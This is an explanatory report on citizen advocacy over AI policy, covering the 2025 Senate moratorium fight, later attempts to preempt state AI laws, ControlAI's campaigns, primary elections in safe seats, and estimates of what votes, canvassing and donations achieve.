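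Senate rules allow a budget bill to pass with a simple majority, but only if its provisions concern the budget. Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition for receiving federal money. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that this backfired. The condition was supposed to apply to $500 million in AI funding, but opponents warned that states could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband programme.

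State officials of both parties opposed the ban. StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject 'irresponsible' state AI law moratorium* reported on a May letter from 40 attorneys general. Another letter came from 260 state legislators, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the ban. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) lists Tennessee's governor among them, which matters because a Tennessee senator, Marsha Blackburn, later decided the outcome.

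Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. One of them was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. In a poll by the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which PYMNTS reported, Americans opposed the ban by three to one and Trump voters by two to one.

### The calls and emails

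Advocacy groups published several counts of the people they had mobilised. Consumer Reports said that nearly 80,000 people had emailed lawmakers to oppose the ban. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, said its campaigns had led more than 100,000 people to warn Congress about "reckless AI policies", a broader subject than the ban. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* describes a petition that the organisation circulated with other groups. These counts should not be added together, because one person could have sent an email through two groups and also signed the petition.

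Even 80,000 people spread across the country leave few in most states. If they were distributed like the population, about 1,700 lived in Tennessee and 330 in Maine, home of another senator whose vote proved important. Over six weeks, the Tennesseans would have sent each of their senators a little under 300 emails a week. That might have put the ban on a list of top issues in a weekly mail report. But most of the emails were probably form messages, and almost no congressional staff say those have a lot of influence.

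Other campaigns focused on phone calls. Fight for the Future's *Stop the AI regulation moratorium* connected people directly to lawmakers' offices and suggested what to say. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Urgent Americans call your senators and tell them you oppose*, asked readers to call every day and request a procedural objection that the ban was unrelated to the budget. A commenter advised callers to focus on their substantive concerns instead, which was probably good advice because the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on such objections, is not accountable to voters.

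### The last day

Blackburn had been the most outspoken Republican critic of the ban. On Sunday 29 June she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on children's safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. With her support, it appeared to have enough votes to pass.

That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis concluding that the exemptions would probably not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The new text also required that state laws not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics said this requirement would apply even to the exempted laws. On Monday, advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

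Meanwhile, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to the Trump administration, was asking Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to attack the compromise on his talk show, *War Room*. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* gives an hour-by-hour account of what followed. Bannon and his guests spent hours urging listeners to contact their senators, and Davis later said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. That would average 90 per senator. The average member of Congress gets roughly 580 calls on a weekday, so staff would probably have noticed the increase.

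Bannon and Davis also had access that ordinary callers lacked. Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone and promised her his audience's support, while Davis asked Trump's team not to back the ban publicly. At about 8pm, Blackburn announced she was abandoning the compromise. An hour later, she and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the ban. Trump made no public statement, and the Senate voted after 4am.

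### How much credit constituents deserve

Opposition to the ban was weaker than the 99–1 margin suggests. Democrats and their allies had 47 votes, and a tie would have defeated the amendment, so it needed four Republicans. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had already come out against the ban. Blackburn brought the total to 50, and Susan Collins of Maine made it 51. The other 48 Republicans who voted for the amendment, including Cruz, joined a side that already had enough votes to win. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the ban.

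Constituents could therefore have changed the result by persuading Blackburn or Collins, or by keeping the ban's existing opponents from giving way. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) mentions 37 attorneys general, 17 governors and existing state laws, but not calls or emails. Her office also disputes that Bannon persuaded her to drop the deal. However, a senator may find it more dignified to credit governors than a talk-show audience. Blackburn also announced in August that she was running for governor of Tennessee, so she may have had her own reasons to defend state powers.

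Republican staff and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis were entirely responsible for the removal of the AI regulatory ban from the bill. Cruz blamed "outside interests" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). People on the losing side may find it convenient to blame an ambush, but a campaigner at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposed the ban, also endorsed Bannon and Davis's account.

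Six weeks of emails had not stopped Blackburn from making a deal with Cruz, so the emails alone were not enough. But the legal analysis, Bannon's conversation with her and the surge of calls all came within about a day, so their effects are almost impossible to separate.

Constituents most likely had a secondary influence. Their messages showed senators that voters in both parties cared about a clause that might otherwise have stayed obscure, and made Bannon's offer of support more credible. Governors and attorneys general also answer to voters, so some of their influence may have come indirectly from the public. Without the state officials and the legal analysis, the five-year version would probably have passed no matter how many constituents sent emails.

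Transformer argues that the vote was more a victory for groups opposed to the tech industry than for AI safety, and thinks a ban covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. Blackburn's behaviour supports this, since she was willing to block frontier safety laws for five years as long as children and artists kept their protections. The vote changed no state law, but it left states free to pass new ones, including the three frontier safety laws that followed.

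### Later attempts at preemption

Supporters of preemption tried again within months. In November 2025 Trump publicly urged Congress to block state AI laws, either in the annual defence bill or in a separate one. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led a late push to add the measure to the defence bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress again drops bid to block state AI laws*.

Many of the same opponents returned. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) describes a letter sent on 25 November. Campaigners offered new form letters, including one titled *Stop Congress from deregulating AI*, which said Americans had "already beat this once". On 2 December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but that Republicans were still looking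 at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Trump stayed silent during the first attempt in July but openly backed the second, which also failed, so his silence cannot fully explain the first defeat. Republicans could pass the budget bill used for the first attempt alone, but the defence bill used for the second needed Democratic votes to get past a filibuster. In *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, MacKenzie credits the second defeat to a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders and unions. However, MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against preemption, and Democratic leaders could have blocked the measure even if few constituents had called.

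Trump's executive order against state AI laws followed in December. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement arguing that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast points out that none of these steps was a statute.

Blackburn's position was also narrower than her July vote might suggest. By April 2026 she was promoting her own bill to create "one rulebook for AI", according to her office's *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). She had objected to blocking state laws before Congress had written national protections, not to preemption as such.

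The 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026 combined a three-year freeze on state laws governing AI development with audits of leading companies every six months. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), even though Trahan is a Democrat. Mail about the draft could not have had much effect that quickly, but Democrats already knew from 2025 how unpopular preemption was.

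Each version of federal preemption since 2025 has left more power to the states. The original ban covered nearly all state AI regulation. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would limit states in only three areas, and it would protect generally applicable state laws and state laws on minors. Trahan's floor preemption would leave states even more power. Many of these concessions address objections that state officials and child-safety groups raised in 2025. But Democrats also gained bargaining power by winning elections, so the concessions can't be attributed to constituent contact alone.

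### ControlAI's tools and message counts

ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it believes such systems could cause human extinction. Its staff brief lawmakers, and its website helps citizens write to them. The group also tries to reach the public through journalists and video creators.

Andrea (2026), who works at ControlAI, reported that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages between December 2024 and January 2026. According to ControlAI, the number of messages had passed 195,000 by mid-2026.

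The first report had about five messages for every person. This may partly be because Americans can write to a House member and two senators, so someone who writes to all three twice has sent six messages. Contacting lawmakers repeatedly is a normal way to take part in politics, but 160,000 messages do not mean that 160,000 constituents are worried about superintelligence. The number of people is more useful than the number of messages to a legislator judging how many votes are at stake.

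Even if all 160,000 messages had gone to Congress, each member would have received an average of about 300 over 14 months, or around five a week. That is too few to put AI on most offices' lists of top issues, unless the messages arrived together or came mostly from a few districts.

Another tool, the Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI*, drafts a message on the topics a user selects and sends it to their representatives. Users can edit the draft, and adding a few sentences about a local school or employer would make an office less likely to treat the email as a form message.

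ControlAI has also briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. It does not say how many US lawmakers took a public position because of the briefings or the messages, so neither method's success in the United States can be measured this way.

### Emails and briefings in Britain

Results from Britain are easier to compare, because ControlAI asked lawmakers there to sign one public statement. It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and describes superintelligence as a threat to national security. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed, 93 from the Westminster Parliament and 32 from the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords.

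An evaluation that lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum separates the effects of emails from those of briefings. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose all this and recommend giving ControlAI more money. Their estimates therefore need more caution than those of an independent evaluation.

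They estimate that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers led directly to about 5 to 10 signatures, which is at least 1,000 emails per signature at the higher estimate and 2,000 at the lower one. By contrast, after a briefing, about 48.5% of the attending lawmakers who had not yet supported the campaign signed.

A briefing is not necessarily a thousand times as effective as an email, because lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who decline. An email could also make a lawmaker willing to meet ControlAI, and the briefing would then get credit for the signature. A briefing also takes far more time than an email. About three full-time staff worked on British lawmakers for 16 months, or around eight working days (60 hours) per signature. If an email takes five minutes, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take 83 to 167 hours. Briefings still look more efficient,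 but by a factor of perhaps two or three, and the emails used volunteers' time.

The emails appear much less effective than the contacts in Bergan's experiments. The 10,000 emails come to about 15 for each of the 650 MPs, and 5 to 10 signatures represent roughly 1% of MPs. Michigan legislators, who represent areas of similar size, became about 12 percentage points more likely to support the anti-bullying bill after at least 22 calls. Signing a statement about human extinction is a bigger step than voting for a little-known school policy, and calls may work better than emails. The British figure also excludes any MPs who became more sympathetic but did not sign.

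In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties cosponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May. By then the Lords had held two debates on superintelligence, but the campaign had not led to any new law.

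Most of those signatures came from lawmakers outside the government, but the British government controls most of the legislative timetable. The AI industry concentrated on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded ministerial meetings about AI, compared with about one for ControlAI. Some of the industry's meetings were probably routine, but they gave it more chances to influence the people who decide which bills move forward.

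### The Big Ask

In Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, mass letter-writing preceded a major climate law. The environmental group launched the campaign with the musician Thom Yorke in May 2005 to demand a law requiring Britain to cut its greenhouse gas emissions. According to lgonza's evaluation, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, roughly 300 per MP. Eventually, 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, signed a motion supporting the proposal. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became the Climate Change Act in November 2008.

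About 485 people wrote for each MP who signed the Friends of the Earth motion (200,000 people and 412 MPs). This ratio is not directly comparable with ControlAI's 1,000 to 2,000 emails per supporter, because the evaluation counts only the signatures it traces to ControlAI's emails, while the Friends of the Earth figure counts every signature. Signing an early day motion, the type Friends of the Earth used, also commits an MP to very little.

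The evaluation's other examples show that public support often brings signatures but not a law. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a Climate and Nature Bill, relied on constituent pressure and won more supporters in Parliament than ControlAI did, though over a longer period.

| Campaign | Public participation | Public positions | Result in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's emails | Over 10,000 emails | About 5 to 10 signatures | None by May 2026 |
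| Big Ask | About 200,000 people wrote to MPs | 412 MPs signed a motion | Climate Change Act 2008 |
| Zero Hour | 75,523 registered supporters | 246 lawmakers backed its bill | The bill stalled in January 2025 |

The Big Ask had advantages that the AI campaigns lack. Most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem. Friends of the Earth had well over 100 staff and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The Conservatives' new leader, David Cameron, also backed a climate bill in 2006, which pressured the Labour government not to fall behind. The letters may have encouraged Cameron, but he was also trying to change his party's image.

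The evaluation covered well-known, relatively successful campaigns, so it cannot show how often such efforts fail. But the Big Ask suggests how letters and professional lobbying can work together. The letters gave MPs in hundreds of constituencies a reason to pay attention, and campaign staff could then ask them all for the same law.

### Calls for the AI Kill Switch Act

ControlAI supplied the text for 5 Calls' page on H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. Callers using the script ask their representative to cosponsor the bill. This request suits a call because a member can act on it without waiting for a committee or a vote. It also makes the campaign easier to evaluate, since Congress publishes cosponsors' names and the dates they signed on.

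Neither 5 Calls nor ControlAI says how many people have called about the bill. ControlAI reports 195,000 messages, but that total covers its campaigns in general. Without knowing which offices received calls and when, nobody can tell whether the calls led cosponsors to sign.

The calls also cannot have prompted the bill, since Lieu and Moran had introduced it before the script asked people to support it. Lieu had an unusually long record on the subject. According to lgonza's evaluation, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI when ControlAI began its campaign in December 2024. Any public positions the campaign won must therefore be counted among later cosponsors. The bill has not become law.

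H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to shut their AI systems down, but it would not stop them from building more capable ones, including superintelligence. ControlAI may see the bill as a useful first step, but an office that records a call as support for H.R. 9917 will not know if the caller wants superintelligence banned.

### A data-centre fight in Tucson

Residents have found it easier to influence decisions about data centres, partly because local officials can often reject a particular project. In 2025 a developer wanted to build a data-centre complex called Project Blue on 290 acres outside Tucson, Arizona. County supervisors voted 3 to 2 in June to approve the land's sale and rezoning. The developer also wanted Tucson to annex the site and supply it with water.

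Hundreds of residents attended public meetings, where many objected to the project's water use, electricity use and secrecy. On 6 August the city council voted 7 to 0 against the annexation, after city staff had spent months working on the plan. Nobody can know how the council would have voted without the protests, but the vote came soon after them, and members had heard the objections in person. The decision blocked the city's part in the project but did not change any general law on data centres.

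The case differed from most campaigns to influence Congress on AI because seven officials controlled the decision, the objectors lived nearby, and they wanted the council to reject one specific proposal. A few hundred people at a meeting can be a serious electoral threat to a city councillor, but a member of Congress would hardly notice the same number spread across the country.

Candidates for higher office have also noticed the opposition to data centres. In a Fox News poll, 70% of voters opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. But this pressure does not necessarily help campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. ControlAI, for example, says it does not support data-centre moratoriums, because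 they do not address extinction risk.

Blocking a project in one jurisdiction may also just move it to another. After the Tucson vote, Project Blue's developer pursued the same site under county rules, with a cooling system that would use much less water. Residents had won a design change and kept the city out of the project, but they had not stopped the data centre.

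## Why most House seats are decided in a primary

Citizens who can't persuade a legislator can try to replace them, and in most House districts their best chance is the primary. The dominant party almost always wins a safe seat in November, so its primary is usually the only election that can change who holds the seat. After the 2026 primaries, Unite America's *The Primary Problem* listed 383 of the 435 House seats, or 88%, as already decided. But in about 150 of those seats, the winner had no primary opponent. That left about 233 districts, just over half the House, where primary voters had a choice that was likely to settle the seat.

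### How many seats are safe

Unite America campaigns to replace party primaries with a single primary open to every candidate and voter, so it has a reason to stress how little the general election decides. The group first uses forecasters' ratings to identify uncompetitive seats, as Merica explains in *The midterms are over. Sort of* (2026). It then counts the people who voted in the dominant party's primary for those seats, excluding primaries with only one candidate.

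*87% Of U.S. House Elections Already Determined In Primaries* (Sherman, 2024) reports that, by this method, 7% of eligible voters effectively chose 87% of the House in 2024. That was 18.1 million people and 380 seats. In 2026, 22.5 million people, or 9.4% of eligible voters, effectively chose 88% of the House. The 7% and 9.4% figures are not quite comparable because Unite America divided by 260 million people for 2024 and 240 million for 2026. On the 2024 base, the 2026 share would be 8.7%. Unite America gives both 378 and 383 as the number of decided seats in 2026, probably because Louisiana had postponed its House primaries until November.

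Many of the other 90% of voters could have voted but stayed home. Some lived in competitive districts or had no contested primary to vote in, so party rules did not shut out the whole 90%.

Unite America's definition of a "safe" seat is fairly loose. It relies on ratings from the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster that classes each seat as solid, likely or leaning for one party, or as a toss-up. In February 2026, Cook rated 36 seats as leaning or toss-ups, including 18 toss-ups, according to *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (Lopez, 2026). Unite America also counted 36 competitive seats earlier, so it apparently treats Cook's "likely" seats as safe.

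FairVote's *Monopoly Politics 2026* (2025) used a stricter test and found fewer safe seats. FairVote, which campaigns for electoral reform, projects each district's result from its presidential vote, with small adjustments for incumbents. It calls a seat safe if the projected margin is at least 12 percentage points.

| Count | Date | Safe or decided | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairVote | April 2025 | 81% | 19% (8% toss-ups, 11% leaning) |
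| Cook | February 2026 | 92% | 8% (toss-ups and leaning) |
| Unite America | September 2026 | 88% | 12% |

### The effect of redistricting

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 Trump asked Texas to redraw its map early to create five more seats that could favour Republicans, and California responded with five for Democrats. Other states followed, including Florida, Missouri, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee and Utah. In spring 2026 a Supreme Court ruling made it harder to challenge partisan maps for weakening minority representation, which made more redrawing possible.

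New maps can remove competition even if neither party gains seats. Suppose one district favours Democrats by 52% to 48% and its neighbour favours Republicans by the same margin. The state can swap voters between them so that each party holds one district by 60% to 40%. The parties still have one seat each, but both seats are now safe.

Strength In Numbers' *This year's U.S. House elections will be least competitive on record* (2026) isolates the effect of the 2025–26 redistricting by applying the same 2024 presidential votes to the old and new maps. The number of districts that either party could reasonably expect to win in an evenly balanced year fell from 42 under the old maps to 33 under the new ones. There were 101 such districts in 1976, so the redistricting sped up a decline that had been under way for decades.

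The number of House seats that Cook rates as toss-ups has also fallen, from 36 in 2022 to 22 at the end of the 2024 campaign and 16 in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Supreme Court supercharges the death of competitive districts*. But the 2026 count came months before the election, and Cook later moved more seats into its competitive categories as the national mood turned against Republicans.

### Safe seats that changed hands

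Safe ratings are forecasts, and some were wrong in November 2026. Unite America had listed 188 seats as decided for Democrats, 195 as decided for Republicans and 52 as competitive. Democrats won at least 258 seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Even if they won all 52 competitive seats, they must also have won at least 18 that Unite America had listed as decided for Republicans. Those 18 seats are 9% of the seats listed as decided for Republicans and 5% of all the seats listed as decided.

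Democrats also surprised professional forecasters by winning more than a dozen House races that all ten forecasters in *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) had rated as toss-ups or as favouring Republicans.

FairVote had expected a very large wave to flip only a few leaning seats. Two days after the election, Republicans had not won any House seat that Trump carried by less than 11 points in 2024, according to a Reuters report quoted in Political Wire's *Few Republican Seats Were Safe* (2026). In a district that Trump won by 11 points, FairVote's formula projects a margin of about 11.5 points for a typical Republican incumbent, just short of safe. Democrats therefore won most or all of the Republican-leaning seats. Some of the districts they flipped had once been considered deep red, according to CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats*.

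In districts where the weaker party won an upset, voters in that party's primary had chosen the new member. Richard Hudson, who ran the Republicans' House campaign committee, lost his North Carolina seat to the Democrat Richard Ojeda, as Riccardi reports in *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect* (2026). Unite America's turnout figures leave out primaries like the one Ojeda won, because Republicans were the dominant party there. Few people could have known in the spring that such a primary would matter. But voting in one takes little effort, and the small turnout gives each voter more influence over who takes the seat if there is an upset.

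### Uncontested primaries and incumbents

Many safe seats have no real contest in either the primary or the general election. In 2024, 169 House members ran unopposed in the primary for a safe seat. *Crowning Congress* (Sherman, 2026) counted 147 such candidates in July 2026, compared with 129 in 2022 and 151 in 2020. *Most Primaries Didn't Matter This Year* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a September count by the Washington Sun of 150 unopposed candidates and 233 others in uncompetitive districts.

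Even a contested primary rarely removes an incumbent. Thirteen members of Congress lost primaries in 2026, according to NPR's *A tumultuous congressional primary season closes with record departures and defeats* (2026). Two were senators and 11 were House members, about 3% of the roughly 370 representatives who sought renomination. New maps contributed to some of these defeats. In Texas, for example, Al Green lost a runoff to Christian Menefee, another sitting Democrat.

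Primary voters have a better chance of deciding who represents them when no incumbent is running. By mid-September 2026, 74 House members had lost or given up their seats, the most before any general election since 1992 (DeSilver, *2026 primary season yields greatest preelection House turnover in over 3 decades*, 2026). Because incumbents rarely lose, primary voters in a safe open seat can choose a representative who will serve for many years.

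It can also take surprisingly few votes to win one. Huang and Otis (2026), in *Fewest votes wins*, describe two crowded primaries for open seats that FairVote considered safe:

| District | Nominee | Votes | Share of primary vote | Votes as share of district population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's 19th | Jim Schwartzel, Republican | 26,153 | 29% | 3.2% |
| Illinois's 9th | Daniel Biss, Democrat | 38,804 | 29% | 5.2% |

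Redistricting made primaries won without a majority more common. New maps shifted the advantage in 14 seats from the incumbent's party to the other party, and in 10 of them the newly favoured party's nominee won with less than half the primary vote. In a crowded field, a few thousand voters who care about AI could decide the nomination if they agree on a candidate. If they split between two candidates with similar views on AI, they could help a third candidate win.

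### Senate and governor races

Primaries also decide many Senate seats, but a smaller share than in the House. Unite America counted 26 of the 35 Senate seats up for election in 2026, or 74%, as decided before November. States cannot redraw their borders to protect a senator, and upsets can happen even in states one party has long controlled. South Carolina, for example, elected Annie Andrews, its first Democratic senator in more than two decades.

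Governors' races follow presidential voting less closely than House races do. Kentucky voted heavily for Trump but elected a Democratic governor in 2019 and 2023. The primary therefore may not settle who will sign or veto a state AI law.

A single vote is usually less likely to change a statewide result because more people vote. But a senator has one of 100 votes rather than one of 435, and a governor can block a bill alone, so these races can still be worth more of a volunteer's time.

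### Registering for the primary that matters

According to *What You Need to Know About Primaries* (Singer, 2026), closed primaries in 16 states excluded about 16.5 million independent voters in 2026. The rules change often. New Mexico recently opened its primaries to independents, while Louisiana and West Virginia restricted some of theirs to party members.

An independent in a closed-primary state can usually vote in the dominant party's primary by registering with that party, and can still vote for any candidate in November. But the deadline can come long before most people are following the race. New York's mid-February deadline for switching parties fell four months before the primary, though people registering for the first time had much longer.

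Singer estimated in March that primaries would effectively decide a quarter of the House by 19 May and half of it by early June, so people who wait for the autumn campaign will often have missed the main contest.

The top-two primaries in California and Washington can lead to a competitive November election even in a safe seat, so voters there may have two chances to choose between candidates with different views on AI.

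### The chance that one vote changes the winner

The value of a vote depends on how close the election is likely to be, which no one knows exactly beforehand. Suppose a forecast has candidate A beating candidate B by *m* votes, with a standard deviation of *s* votes, which measures how far off the forecast might be. If the possible margins roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the chance that one net vote changes the winner is approximately:

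*P* ≈ *φ*(*m* ÷ *s*) ÷ *s*

Here *φ* is the standard normal density, the height of a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is about 0.4 at the centre and falls quickly on either side. The formula uses the height at a margin of zero because an extra vote matters only when the candidates would otherwise be tied or one vote apart. Getting a non-voter to vote for A adds one vote to A's margin, while persuading a voter to switch from B to A adds two.

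The following illustrations use invented but plausible numbers:

| Illustration | Expected margin (*m*) | Uncertainty (*s*) | Chance that one vote changes the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close primary | 0 | 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Toss-up general election | 0 | 28,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Safe general election | 120,000 | 24,000 | 1 in 16 billion |

In the close primary, the chance is 0.399 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.00004 (1 in 25,000). The chance is lower in the toss-up general election because more people vote, which spreads the possible margins over a wider range. In the safe general election, the expected margin is five standard deviations from zero, where the density is about 0.0000015.

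The last figure is much too precise, because large national swings happen more often than a bell curve implies. Suppose a wave big enough to turn the safe seat into a toss-up has a 1% chance of happening, and *s* is still 24,000. One vote then has about a 1 in 6 million chance of changing the winner. That is thousands of times higher than 1 in 16 billion, but still about 240 times lower than in the close primary.

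A general election vote can be worth more than a primary vote. If one candidate is expected to win a primary by 20,000 votes and *s* is 10,000, the chance that one vote changes the winner falls to about 1 in 185,000, well below the chance in a toss-up general election. A vote's value also depends on how much the candidates differ. A vote in the close primary is 2.8 times as likely to change the winner as one in the toss-up general election, but it is worth less if the primary candidates differ less than about a third as much as the two parties' nominees do on the issues the voter cares about.

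### A volunteer's estimates

Before the June 2026 primary in New York's 12th district, Tom Smith, a volunteer for Alex Bores, wrote a post estimating how much individuals could affect such races. The post, *Gears for political races*, argues that people worried about AI should take part in elections far more. Smith based the canvassing figures mostly on volunteers' experience. Bores later lost, but one defeat is little evidence of whether the estimates were right.

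Smith reports that about 2% of open-seat primaries come down to 100 votes or fewer. Those margins span 200 votes, from a loss by 100 to a win by 100, so one vote would have an average chance of about 2% ÷ 200, or 1 in 10,000, of changing the winner. One vote is less likely to change the winner of the close primary in the table, which has only a 0.8% chance of a margin that small. Low-turnout primaries probably explain much of the difference. Some of these may be the weaker party's primaries in safe seats, where its nominee usually loses in November.

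Smith also estimates that 250 votes would have raised Bores's chance of winning by about 1 percentage point, or 1 in 25,000 per vote, the same as the result for the close primary. The estimate therefore assumes an even race with an uncertainty of about 10,000 votes. That assumption is reasonable for a contested primary in a safe seat, where Unite America's figures imply an average turnout of about 97,000. But adding a point would have taken about 410 votes if Bores was expected to lose by 10,000, and about 1,850 if he was expected to lose by 20,000.

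The post's third estimate is that a good canvasser talking to people on the street gains a third of a vote an hour, and a weaker one gains a tenth. At those rates, raising the chance of victory by one percentage point takes 750 to 2,500 hours. Smith calculates that 100 motivated people handing out flyers for two weeks could raise it by 13 points, but this assumes that each works eight hours every day, and Smith says volunteers typically work shifts of two to four hours. At three hours a day, the same group would add about 5 points at the higher rate and 1.7 at the lower one.

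Canvassers estimated that they gained nearly one vote an hour. Smith lowered this estimate because volunteers exaggerate, voters are polite, and some voters would have supported Bores anyway. But Smith guessed how much to lower it, and nobody checked how the people the canvassers spoke to voted.

### What experiments say about canvassing

Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly choosing whom to canvass. In 1998 the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green had canvassers visit randomly chosen voters at home in New Haven, Connecticut, and encourage them to vote. Their paper, *The Effects of Canvassing, Telephone Calls, and Direct Mail on Voter Turnout* (2000), found that the visits raised turnout by about 9 percentage points among the people canvassers reached. Later experiments have generally found smaller effects.

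If a canvasser has six conversations an hour and each raises a person's chance of voting by 4 percentage points, the canvasser adds 0.24 voters an hour. When all of them support the canvasser's candidate, the candidate gains 0.24 votes an hour, which is within Smith's range. If they split 60% to 40% in the candidate's favor, the net gain is only about 0.05 votes an hour. Encouraging people to vote therefore works best when a campaign already knows who its supporters are. Bores's volunteers tried to reach known supporters by collecting their contact details and reminding them to vote after polls opened.

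Changing people's minds is harder. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), and their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact on which candidate people chose was zero. Early contact sometimes changed people's views, but the effect faded before election day.

Voters are easier to persuade in primaries, because they can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. This fits Smith's account, in which many people the volunteers met knew only a few facts about Bores, often from attack ads. But at six conversations an hour, Smith's higher estimate would require nearly six net votes per 100 conversations. That rate is possible in a primary, but high enough that a cautious volunteer would plan on the lower estimate.

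### What donations can achieve

US citizens and permanent residents can donate to candidates anywhere in the country, so donors can choose the races where their money is most likely to matter. In 2026 an individual could give each candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election.

Smith estimates that a $3,500 donation to Bores gained about 25 votes ($140 each) if made on the day he launched his campaign, but only about 4 ($875 each) if made shortly before the primary. Early money gives a campaign time to hire staff and helps convince other donors and potential endorsers that the candidate is serious. Smith explains the 25-vote figure less clearly, and it is probably the least reliable of the estimates.

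Smith cites the 2026 Democratic primary for Iowa's Senate seat as evidence that spending wins votes. Zach Wahls led Josh Turek by about 15 points before a super PAC spent around $10 million supporting Turek, who won by about 25. If the spending caused the whole change, it gained about 75,000 net votes at around $130 each. But primary polls often shift as voters learn who is running, and Smith picked this race because the change was so large, so the true cost per vote could be several times higher. Jeyaretnam's analysis found that several of the Democrats who won unexpectedly in the November general election had spent much less than their opponents.

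The table applies Smith's estimates to a close primary in which 250 net votes add one point to the chance of winning.

| Action | Net votes | Chance of changing the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | 1 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Canvassing for three hours | 0.3 to 1 | 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 25,000 |
| Spending a few hours contacting friends | 2 to 4 | 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 6,250 |
| Donating $3,500 shortly before the primary | 4 | 1 in 6,250 |
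| Donating $3,500 on launch day | 25 | 1 in 1,000 |

Contacting friends looks better than canvassing, but most people soon run out of friends in the district. An early donor also knows less about whether the race will be close. If the uncertainty at launch is 20,000 votes rather than 10,000, the chance that an early donation changes the result falls to about 1 in 2,000, which is still higher than the chance for a late donation.

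By Smith's account, Leading the Future's network spent $10 million against Bores, as much as about 2,900 people giving the maximum for a primary. Few campaigns have nearly that many such donors. Among candidates who raised substantial money in open House primaries, Smith found that the median had only 28 donors who gave the full $7,000. A few dozen committed donors can therefore make an ordinary campaign much better funded, but they can't match a super PAC that has decided to defeat one candidate as a warning to others.

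## Whether fear of a primary changes how legislators act

Members of Congress vote slightly differently while they still face a primary, but in the House the difference is only about two votes per thousand. Surveys suggest that fear of primary voters matters more when a legislator has to accept a compromise. Few incumbents lose primaries, but all who run again have to consider the possibility, so fear of losing could in principle change policy more than the defeats do.

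### Rejecting a partial victory

Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, in *Rejecting Compromise* (2020), studied why legislators vote against bills that would give them part of what they want. In June 2014 they emailed a survey about fuel taxes to every US state legislator with a public email address (described in their working paper, *Legislative Holdouts*, 2014). They chose a tax because a tax rate is a single number, so it is easy to tell whether a bill moves policy towards the rate a legislator prefers.

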